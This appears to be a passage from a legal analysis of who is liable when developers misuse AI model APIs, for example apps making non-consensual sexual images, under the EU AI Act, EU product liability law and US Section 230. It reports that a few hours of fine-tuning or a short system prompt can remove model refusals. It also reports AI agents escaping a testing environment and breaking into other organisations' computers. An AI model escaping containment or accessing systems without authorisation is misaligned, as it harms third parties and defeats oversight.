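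An API customer often won't know how much computation the original training took. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines set fallback thresholds for developers who cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is lower than the threshold in the example, but still more than 500,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning job.

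The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Small changes that remove safeguards

The threshold is flawed because computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning through the API was enough to undo GPT-4's safeguards, and Williams and colleagues also cite researchers who cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model that anyone can download. Under the threshold, a developer becomes a provider if it spends more than 10²⁵ operations improving a model's Finnish, but not if it removes the model's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning.

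The threshold works better as a measure of new capability. According to Slaughter and May, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission could therefore argue that a small but very dangerous modification is enough to make the developer a provider. But its FAQ treats the figure more like a fixed rule, so a developer below it can feel fairly safe.

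The Commission set the threshold so high because it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Small firms benefit most, since they are least able to afford the paperwork. This is a good reason not to impose a model provider's duties on every firm that fine-tunes. A lower threshold would also do little against deliberate abuse, because the developer's extra duty would be to document its changes, and a firm that sells fake nudes is unlikely to do that honestly. The Commission's reason is less convincing for careless developers, because checking whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning takes little effort and would catch many accidents.

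A few months before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues considered several alternatives. Legislators could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by making some of them test modified models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Because these developers are so many and so varied, the rules would need criteria to identify those likely to raise risks to an unacceptable level. Legislators could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications, perhaps by limiting the fine-tuning it allows. Original developers have the money and expertise to do this, but they might become too restrictive, and a regulator might be unable to step in directly if their safeguards failed. A lighter approach would be to clarify how liability law applies to downstream developers, or to issue voluntary guidance, though this may not reduce the risks enough.

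One recommendation is to issue guidance and include modification risks in any rules for the original developers, while preparing to regulate some downstream developers if necessary. Starting with the original developer seems right for models behind an API, because that developer decides what fine-tuning to offer and can switch off a modified model that turns out to be dangerous. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

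### The ban on sexual-image tools

The EU has since regulated downstream developers directly for one kind of misuse, without any compute threshold. Article 5, which lists the AI practices that the Act prohibits, did not originally cover tools that make sexual images of real people. The Commission identified this as a potential gap in its annual review, according to the Portuguese government's digital portal in *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

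The ban on non-consensual material covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish pictures or pictures of people who do not exist. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market that it intends to be used to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system without "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct any misuse that the provider observes or people report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

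AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued in April that the ban should apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, partly out of concern for open-source developers. The final text takes much the same approach to general-purpose tools, but safeguards are no defence for an app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent.

It is less certain whether the ban can apply to a model provider, because it covers AI systems, not models. A provider could argue that it sells only a model and that its customer makes the system. However, Article 3 also recognises "general-purpose AI systems", which other companies can integrate into their own, and an image API with built-in filters looks rather like one. The preamble to the Omnibus lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and whoever trains the model normally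 does both. It also suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a platform or web interface, could track and report misuse. The better reading is probably that an image API can count as a system, but no court has yet ruled on the new ban.

If a system prompt of a few sentences is enough to make a model produce the images, it is hard to call that prompt a significant technical modification. The model provider would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

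### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

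The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. They went to companies that develop or market models, not to the small firms that build on their APIs.

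In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His warning followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews article, describes one agent that escaped OpenAI's testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

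Those incidents did not involve a customer's misuse. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests to the two companies also covered how they monitor the use of their models. The answers could be very relevant to an abusive app, though they go to the AI Office and not to the app's victims.

Downstream developers can now also complain through a reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for them, for example if a model provider's documentation falls short.

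An abusive app and the model behind it will often have different regulators. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, but it supervises an app only if the same corporate group made both the app and the model, or if the app is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Even then there are exceptions. National authorities supervise all other apps, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point for this work. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, which cites the European Parliament's research service.

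### The invented case under the AI Act

Suppose the five-person firm is in the EU. It sells the companion and image app under its own name, so it is the provider of an AI system. It has not become the provider of the model, because it rewrote the system prompt without training the model. Article 25 does not apply yet, and it would not matter here if it did, because making sexual images is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

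None of this helps the firm, because it set up the app to make sexual images of real people, which has been enough to break Article 5 since 2 December 2026. If it had shut the app down in November, the new ban would not apply, although national criminal law might.

A national authority can order the app off the market and fine the firm. For breaches of Article 5, the maximum fine is normally the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. If the firm takes in €500,000 a year, it faces at most €35,000. That is a weak deterrent, and paying the fine would reduce the €200,000 that the victims hope to claim.

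The model provider has probably met its duties to the firm under Article 53 if it supplied proper documentation. If its model has systemic risk, the AI Office can also ask how the provider deals with misuse, but €2 million in losses from one app would hardly amount to a systemic risk.

Article 5 is a greater danger to the model provider if its API counts as an AI system. The provider has a good defence if its filters normally block fake nudes and the firm had to work hard to get round them. Its defence is poor if a simple system prompt was enough, or if it ignored a victim's complaint. It could be in breach for having weak safeguards even before anyone complained, whereas under the Chinese rules its position depends mainly on what it knew or should have known. With a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, it would face a maximum fine of €700 million, or 350 times the victims' losses. Any compensation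 for the victims depends on other European and national laws.

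## Who must compensate the victim in the European Union?

The AI Act does not give someone harmed by a generated image a general right to damages. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how market surveillance authorities and the AI Office enforce the Act. The fines they impose do not go to the victim.

The victim has to rely mainly on product liability law, which the EU has just rewritten, and on each country's law of fault. Product liability is easier for her to use because she need not prove carelessness, but it does not cover many of the losses that generated content causes.

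### A new law, in some countries

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products placed on the market on 9 December under neither law, so the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules apply to software.

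The Directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December. Many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

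If a country misses the deadline, its old rules remain in force. A victim there cannot enforce the Directive against a private company, but may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Is a model behind an API a component?

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and the preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The Hangzhou court that classed generative AI as a service would have struggled to reach that result under this directive.

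A component is any item, tangible or not, integrated into a product or connected to it. The definition includes a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A companion app cannot reply without its model, so a model behind an API seems to fit either description. The preamble excludes internet access because the product's manufacturer cannot control it. A model provider might compare itself to an internet provider, but the developer chooses the model and builds the app around it.

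If the model is a component, two companies can be liable under Article 8. The downstream developer is liable for the whole app, including any defective component it chose to integrate. The model provider is liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. If the provider is outside the EU, the victim may also be able to sue its representative in the EU, and the representative that the AI Act requires appears to fit the Directive's definition.

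A defendant could still object that the harm came from information, which is not a product according to the preamble. The preamble gives the content of media files as an example, and that would include a fake nude. The victim would answer that she is suing over the software that made the file, not the file itself. Her answer seems better for an image that would not exist without the app. It is much harder to separate the software from the information when a chatbot gives bad advice.

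### Is a model defective if it obeys?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Expectations are judged by those of the public at large, so an app can be defective even if it works exactly as its developer intended and the victim never bought or used it. An app built to generate nude images of real people is clearly defective under this test.

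The model is a more difficult case because it followed its customer's instructions. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which the preamble says includes some misuse, such as the behaviour of children or of a machine operator who loses concentration. But in discussing which malfunctions are obvious enough to prove a defect, the preamble limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That limit would exclude a developer's request for illegal images, which is predictable but unlawful.

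That passage cannot mean that a manufacturer may ignore criminals altogether, because the preamble also says that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and most people who exploit such weaknesses are breaking the law. Whether a product is defective also depends on the safety that the law requires, so if the AI Act's new ban on fake nudes covers image APIs, a lack of safeguards would be strong evidence of a defect.

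The sensible test of whether a model is defective is probably how hard the developer had to work to misuse it. A lock is defective if a hairpin opens it, but not merely because a locksmith can open it with an hour and the right tools. A warning in the terms of use would not change the result, because the preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Even a provider whose model looks unsafe has another defence. Under Article 11, the maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This would cover, for example, a supplier that makes a bolt to its customer's specification. A system prompt closely matches the wording, since the developer sends it as instructions to the model provider's servers with every request. Even if a court decided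 that "instructions" means specifications agreed between firms, the prompt would still be part of the app's design.

The defence ought to succeed when a developer has forced a reasonably safe model to produce something illegal. It is less convincing when the model would have made the images for anyone who asked, because the model's weakness is then part of the cause. The Directive does not specify what happens when the developer's misuse and the model's weakness both contributed, and its rules are too new for any court to have decided the question.

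Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a model provider generally cannot be liable for compliance risks that arise solely from how a customer applies the model, with narrow exceptions such as a failure to warn about known limitations. They suggest keeping the base model available for comparison. If the base model behaves well under standard test conditions, the fault reasonably lies with the customisation.

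This works for accidents but is too generous for deliberate misuse, because a model can refuse every harmful request in a standard test and still comply with them after a two-sentence system prompt. The comparison would be fairer if the testers also tried some hostile prompts on the base model.

### When somebody else did wrong

Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. If the victim establishes that the model is defective, its provider owes her full compensation even if an end user typed the request or a thief used a stolen API key.

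The downstream developer is probably not a third party in this sense. The preamble describes a third party as someone "other than a potentially liable economic operator", and the developer is potentially liable as the app's manufacturer. So the model provider can use the developer's wrongdoing in its component defence. If that defence fails, Article 12 makes the two companies jointly and severally liable.

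A court may reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. This could apply to a user who tricked a companion app into harmful conversations and then suffered from them, but not to a victim who never used the app.

A company that has paid the victim can seek a contribution from the other liable companies under national law. Article 12 also lets a small software supplier agree with its customer that the customer will not seek a contribution from it. The drafters evidently had in mind a small supplier and a large manufacturer, but in the API market the supplier is usually large. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. Article 15 stops companies from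 limiting what they owe the victim, whatever they agree among themselves.

### Fine-tuning and control

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes its manufacturer. Safety legislation may define "substantial". Where it does not, the Directive asks whether the change:

- alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee; and
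- creates a new hazard, changes its nature or increases the risk.

A few hours of fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals could satisfy both conditions, but would fall far below the Commission's one-third guideline under the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that a company becomes a new provider and a new manufacturer at the same moment. Their proposed test, which combines computation with an assessment of the risks the change adds, would improve on computation alone.

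A model provider may remain liable for a model that a customer fine-tunes through its API. A modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out or authorises it, and here the provider does the training on its own servers at the customer's request. The provider therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the model was safe when first released. It would presumably reply that it had authorised fine-tuning in general but not a job that broke its terms. A court might accept this if the customer had disguised the training data, but should be more sceptical if the provider never looked at the data.

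### Getting at the evidence

A victim who has only a screenshot has little evidence. Under Article 9, once she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. For an abusive app, the useful evidence would be the system prompt, the filter warnings and any earlier complaints.

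The duty to disclose evidence falls on defendants. The preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a victim who sues only the app's developer may not be able to get the model provider's records. This gives her a reason to sue both from the start. Even then, a provider cannot hand over prompts it never kept, which is a drawback of Zero Data Retention for the victim.

She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 helps her with several presumptions. The court presumes a defect if:

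- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In complicated cases, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under the preamble, she does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

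The second presumption could matter a lot for fake nudes, because an app that breaks the AI Act's new ban may be breaking a mandatory safety rule. A defendant could argue that the ban protects dignity and privacy, not mental health, but that seems a narrow reading of a rule about images that predictably make people ill.

### Which losses count

Article 6 has a closed list of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
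- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

Compensation covers the financial consequences of such damage, for example lost income and the cost of therapy after a psychological injury. It covers pain and suffering only as far as national law does.

The list does not include damage to reputation, and according to the preamble, pure financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Hacker and Holweg cite a case brought by noyb, a privacy group, in which ChatGPT had falsely claimed that a man murdered his children. The Directive does not cover the damage to his name, even if the chatbot was defective. It also does not cover money lost through a bad decision. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company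 selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people but not for the money that the agent loses them.

Two women in similar fake pictures could therefore have different claims. A woman who develops depression that a doctor diagnoses can claim under the Directive, but one who is humiliated and loses a job offer without becoming ill would have to claim under another law.

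### Fault, privacy and the first judgments

The Directive leaves other claims intact. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it. The German code protects specific interests such as health and property, and the courts have added a general right of personality that covers a person's image and reputation. German law also allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect people like the victim, and the courts may well treat the AI Act's ban on fake nudes as such a statute.

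A victim can easily prove that a developer who ordered the images was at fault. To prove that the model provider was at fault, the victim has to show that a careful company would have acted differently, which is similar to the position in China.

The victim may also have a claim under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for a breach of its rules, including for distress, and a realistic fake of an identifiable woman plausibly involves her personal data. The developer is normally responsible because it decides what the app is for. A model provider that merely processes data on the developer's behalf is liable only if it breaks its own duties or departs from the developer's lawful instructions.

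German courts have held AI companies responsible for what their models write. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely written on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated this as xAI's own statement because it came from an account that xAI ran. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI had blamed the users, but the court disagreed because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

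In both cases the same company had trained the model and run the chatbot. When an app uses somebody else's model, the Hamburg reasoning suggests that the developer is liable, because it speaks to the public under its own name. Under the Munich reasoning, liability seems to fall more on the model provider, at least if an ordinary prompt is enough to produce the unlawful output.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

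The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier, without introducing strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. Because the directive worked through national fault law, it could have helped with losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as harm from discrimination.

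The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe does not need more regulation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, about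 the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a product.

The AI Act has no general right to compensation, so Kokalari's argument does not help an injured person much. The phone charger is not a very good example either, because the new Product Liability Directive already covers a house fire caused by a defective AI product. The case for new legislation is stronger for harm to reputation, privacy and finances, where victims still have to prove fault with whatever evidence they can get.

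Reviving the 2022 text would only partly fix this. Its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, which do not include apps that make fake nudes. For other systems, a court would have presumed causation only where proof was excessively difficult, and the victim would still have had to prove fault. The opponents' objection to the timing is also reasonable, since nobody yet knows how well the new product liability rules will work.

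### The invented case under European liability law

Suppose the five-person firm and the model provider both released their products after 8 December 2026, and the victims live in Germany. Of their €2 million in losses, €800,000 comes from diagnosed psychological injuries, including the cost of therapy and lost income. The other €1.2 million comes from damage to reputation, privacy and careers.

The firm is liable for the €800,000 under the new product liability law, whether or not it was careless. It is also liable for most or all of the rest under the ordinary law of fault, because it set out to make the images. The firm has only €200,000, so the victims need a claim against the model provider.

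If the firm had to work hard to get round the provider's safeguards, the model was probably not defective, and even if it was, the provider would have a strong component defence. The victims would then share €200,000, unless the provider had been careless in some other way.

If a few sentences in the system prompt were enough, the victims have a fair argument that the model was defective. If they also defeat the component defence, they can collect the whole €800,000 from the provider, even though the firm was the main wrongdoer and end users typed the requests. If the firm's €200,000 then goes towards the other losses, the victims recover €1 million in total. They may get less, because the provider can try to recover its payment from the firm and would compete with them for that money.

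To recover more, the victims would have to prove that the provider was at fault. Suppose, as in the Chinese example, that the provider ignored a complaint when losses had reached €1.2 million, and that the later losses divide in the same proportions. Damage to reputation, privacy and careers would then make up 60% of the remaining €800,000, or €480,000. A German court could hold the provider liable for that amount plus the €800,000 for psychological injury, a total of €1.28 million. The victims would still be at least €520,000 short, even after taking everything the firm has.

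## Does the immunity of online platforms protect a model provider?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most civil claims over what other people post on them. If it also protected model providers, it would end many lawsuits over a customer's misuse before a court considered who was careless. It probably doesn't protect them when the model composed the text or image, though no American appeals court appears to have decided the question.

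### What Section 230 requires

Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives the standard example of a person who defames someone on Facebook. That person is responsible for the post, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. The statute forbids courts to treat the "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A defendant must meet every element of this provision to be immune.

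A model provider can easily show that it offers an interactive computer service. The U.S. Code's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* defines the term to include any service or system that gives multiple users access to a server, as an API does.

Section 230 also requires that the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim does, but a claim that a company misdescribed its own service usually does not. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how an Illinois appeals court let parents sue Care.com, a service for finding nannies, over its statements about background checks. A model provider that exaggerates its safeguards could face a similar claim. Some courts also treat claims about dangerous design as outside Section 230. This helps explain why the plaintiffs in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case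 about a teenager's suicide, called the chatbot a defective product.

The immunity covers only information that comes from *another* information content provider, which is the hardest requirement for a model provider to meet. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". One piece of content can therefore have several providers, and a service that is one of them gets no protection for it.

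Read literally, "in part" would cover a website that corrected the spelling of a libellous post. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, avoided that result in its 2008 Roommates.com decision by holding that a service loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site in that case lost protection for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, but kept it for a blank box in which users could write what they liked.

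Since Zeran v. America Online, a 1997 federal appeals decision, courts have generally held that a service that qualifies for the immunity keeps it even if it ignores a complaint.

But the defendant has to prove that it qualifies for the immunity, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms. The immunity is also now less useful for ending a lawsuit early. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from lawsuit, as the technology blog Techdirt puts it. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) explains that a company can no longer appeal immediately if its defence fails at the start of a case. A model provider with a good argument might therefore still have to pay for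 years of litigation.

### What it leaves out

Section 230 has exceptions for:

- federal criminal law, including the law on child sexual abuse material;
- intellectual property law;
- laws on the privacy of electronic communications;
- certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions, since 2018.

States can enforce their own laws only where these are consistent with Section 230.

Section 230's intellectual property exception could help some victims of fake nudes. A woman who took the original photograph herself normally owns the copyright, so she can sue over copying and Section 230 does not block the claim. A state-law claim for misuse of her likeness is less certain. The Ninth Circuit applies the exception only to federal intellectual property law, so defendants can still invoke the immunity against such claims there, but other courts disagree with that reading.

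### Is the model a tool or an author?

The best argument for protecting model providers is that their tools are neutral. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Courts have protected providers of neutral tools before. In Goddard v. Google (2009), the court protected Google even though it had suggested keywords to fraudulent advertisers, because the advertisers decided which to use. An API provider can add that it usually receives instructions from two outsiders, the developer and the end user.

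The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* offers model providers some further support because it also covers suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. A provider could argue that its model digests and reorganises the text it learned from.

The argument against immunity is that the model composes the words. When someone gives a chatbot a name and asks for a biography, the model writes the sentences. Writing in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, a lawyer whose firm is suing Google over a chatbot's statements anticipates the reply that chatbots merely "remix" their training data. The lawyer argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot made it. Human authors also rearrange words they have seen elsewhere.

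Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media. He contrasted programs that write poetry or polemics with software that only picks, chooses, analyses or digests content. His remark was not a ruling, and a Senate bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity did not pass.

The case against immunity is stronger. A ghostwriter who accepts every commission on the same terms is neutral in the Katten lawyers' sense, but she still writes the book. The passage about digesting content helps a company qualify as an interactive computer service, but it does not turn the company's own output into somebody else's.

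### Copying, inventing and obeying

Suppose a chatbot with web search answers a question about a restaurant by quoting a customer's false review word for word. The customer provided the information, so the company running the chatbot has a good claim to immunity, much as a search engine would. Summarizing the review is riskier for the company, particularly if the summary makes the accusation worse.

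The case for immunity is weakest if the chatbot instead invents a conviction for poisoning guests. The user only asked whether the food was good, and nobody else provided the false information.

An unlawful system prompt is a harder case because the developer plainly wanted the result. If the prompt contains a false accusation and tells the model to repeat it, the developer provided the accusation and the model only passed it on. If the prompt tells the model to make up something damaging about a named politician, the model generates the accusation. The model provider would argue under Roommates.com that only the developer contributed the unlawful part, because the developer asked for a lie. But the developer did not write the accusation that damages the politician's reputation.

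Fake nudes seem to be an easier case. The developer requests the picture and the end user may upload an ordinary photograph, but the unlawful image does not exist until the model generates it. The developer and the model provider are then each responsible "in part" for creating the image, so neither should have immunity.

### Scam ads on Facebook

The closest rulings concern advertising tools, which resemble an API in that a customer gives instructions and the company's software produces the content.

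Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, began learning in 2019 that Facebook ads were using his name and likeness to promote fraudulent investments. A California state court dismissed his lawsuit in 2022, mainly under Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court. *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that on 17 June 2024 the federal court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss his claims for negligence and misuse of his likeness. Forrest alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched images, text and video, and used generative AI to make the ads more attractive. The court held only that the parties had a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the ads illegal, and did not find that the software had done what he alleged.

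Bouck v. Meta went further. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court issued on 24 March 2026. The plaintiffs had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads, joined WhatsApp groups and bought shares in a Chinese company that became almost worthless. At least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst.

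The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes new ad text and alters images with generative AI. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". It produced ads with that phrase, but also new ones that promised readers an escape from living paycheck to paycheck. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) highlights his distinction between structuring the information users provide, which a service may do, and creating the information itself, which it may not.

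Seeborg also rejected Meta's claim that it did not know what was in the ads because software reviewed them. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and that some of the ads were obviously fraudulent. If other judges agree, a model provider could have trouble denying knowledge of a request that its own filters had examined. Goldman, a law professor, complains that Seeborg dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. His criticism seems fair, since a filter can scan a request without anyone at the company understanding it.

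Seeborg dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta, on the same day. Those plaintiffs had complained that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, not that its AI helped write them, and Section 230 protects that kind of promotion. A model provider's position looks much more like Meta's in Bouck, because the provider sells content generation.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Seeborg nevertheless dismissed Bouck on 11 June 2026 under a federal statute that bars certain state-law class actions over securities fraud. The plaintiffs had overcome the immunity by arguing that Meta itself made the false statements, but that argument also brought the case within the statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July. The March ruling had only assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and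 no trial in that case will test them.

Baran and colleagues think Seeborg went further than he needed to. He could have denied Meta immunity because it had contributed materially to the ads, without calling it their creator. The difference may matter once immunity is denied. Someone who helps another person break the law is usually liable only if they knew about it, whereas some laws make the creator of a false ad liable whether or not they knew it was false. Other courts do not have to follow Bouck.

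On 10 August 2026 the court in Forrest's case found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data on how its tools had altered the scam ads. Where the data is incomplete, the court will presume that every alteration the tools created for an ad appeared in a version shown to users. Meta must also pay Forrest's legal fees. Even a model provider that offers Zero Data Retention has to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. Without the prompts, the provider may also struggle to prove that a customer, not the model, supplied the unlawful words.

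Using AI to filter content is safer than using it to generate content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites Ryan v. X Corp., in which the same California court held in December 2024 that a website does not lose its immunity by moderating posts with AI. In August 2026, the law firm still described whether the immunity covers generated output as an open question.

### When the platform helps the developer

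In United States v. EZ Lynk, the US government sued a company whose system lets drivers download programs, known as tunes, to customise their vehicles. Some tunes, called delete tunes, disable emission controls. The trial court held that Section 230 protected EZ Lynk because other companies had written the tunes.

On 20 August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, disagreed. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with a maker of delete tunes about two years before the system's launch, and that the two companies jointly ran a Facebook group where drivers got help installing the tunes. Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed these allegations were true. It reasoned that EZ Lynk would then have recruited and collaborated with the makers, and so would not have been a neutral intermediary.

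Goldman objects that every app store sets technical specifications and checks that apps work. His objection would be serious if ordinary technical support were enough to lose immunity, but the allegations against EZ Lynk were more specific. A model provider that publishes documentation and answers routine questions should be in a better position than one whose engineers help a customer tune a prompt for sexual images of real people. The second provider would risk its immunity even before a court considered who composed the output.

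### Why OpenAI did not invoke Section 230

In Walters v. OpenAI, radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against him. A journalist had asked it to summarise a real lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia state court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and he had not believed the accusation, so the court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had not proved fault by OpenAI or any damages.

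OpenAI won without using Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that this was tactical, since OpenAI could win under ordinary defamation law without risking a bad precedent on Section 230. This inference about OpenAI's thinking is plausible because an invented accusation is about the worst test case a model provider could choose, and a defeat would have encouraged other plaintiffs.

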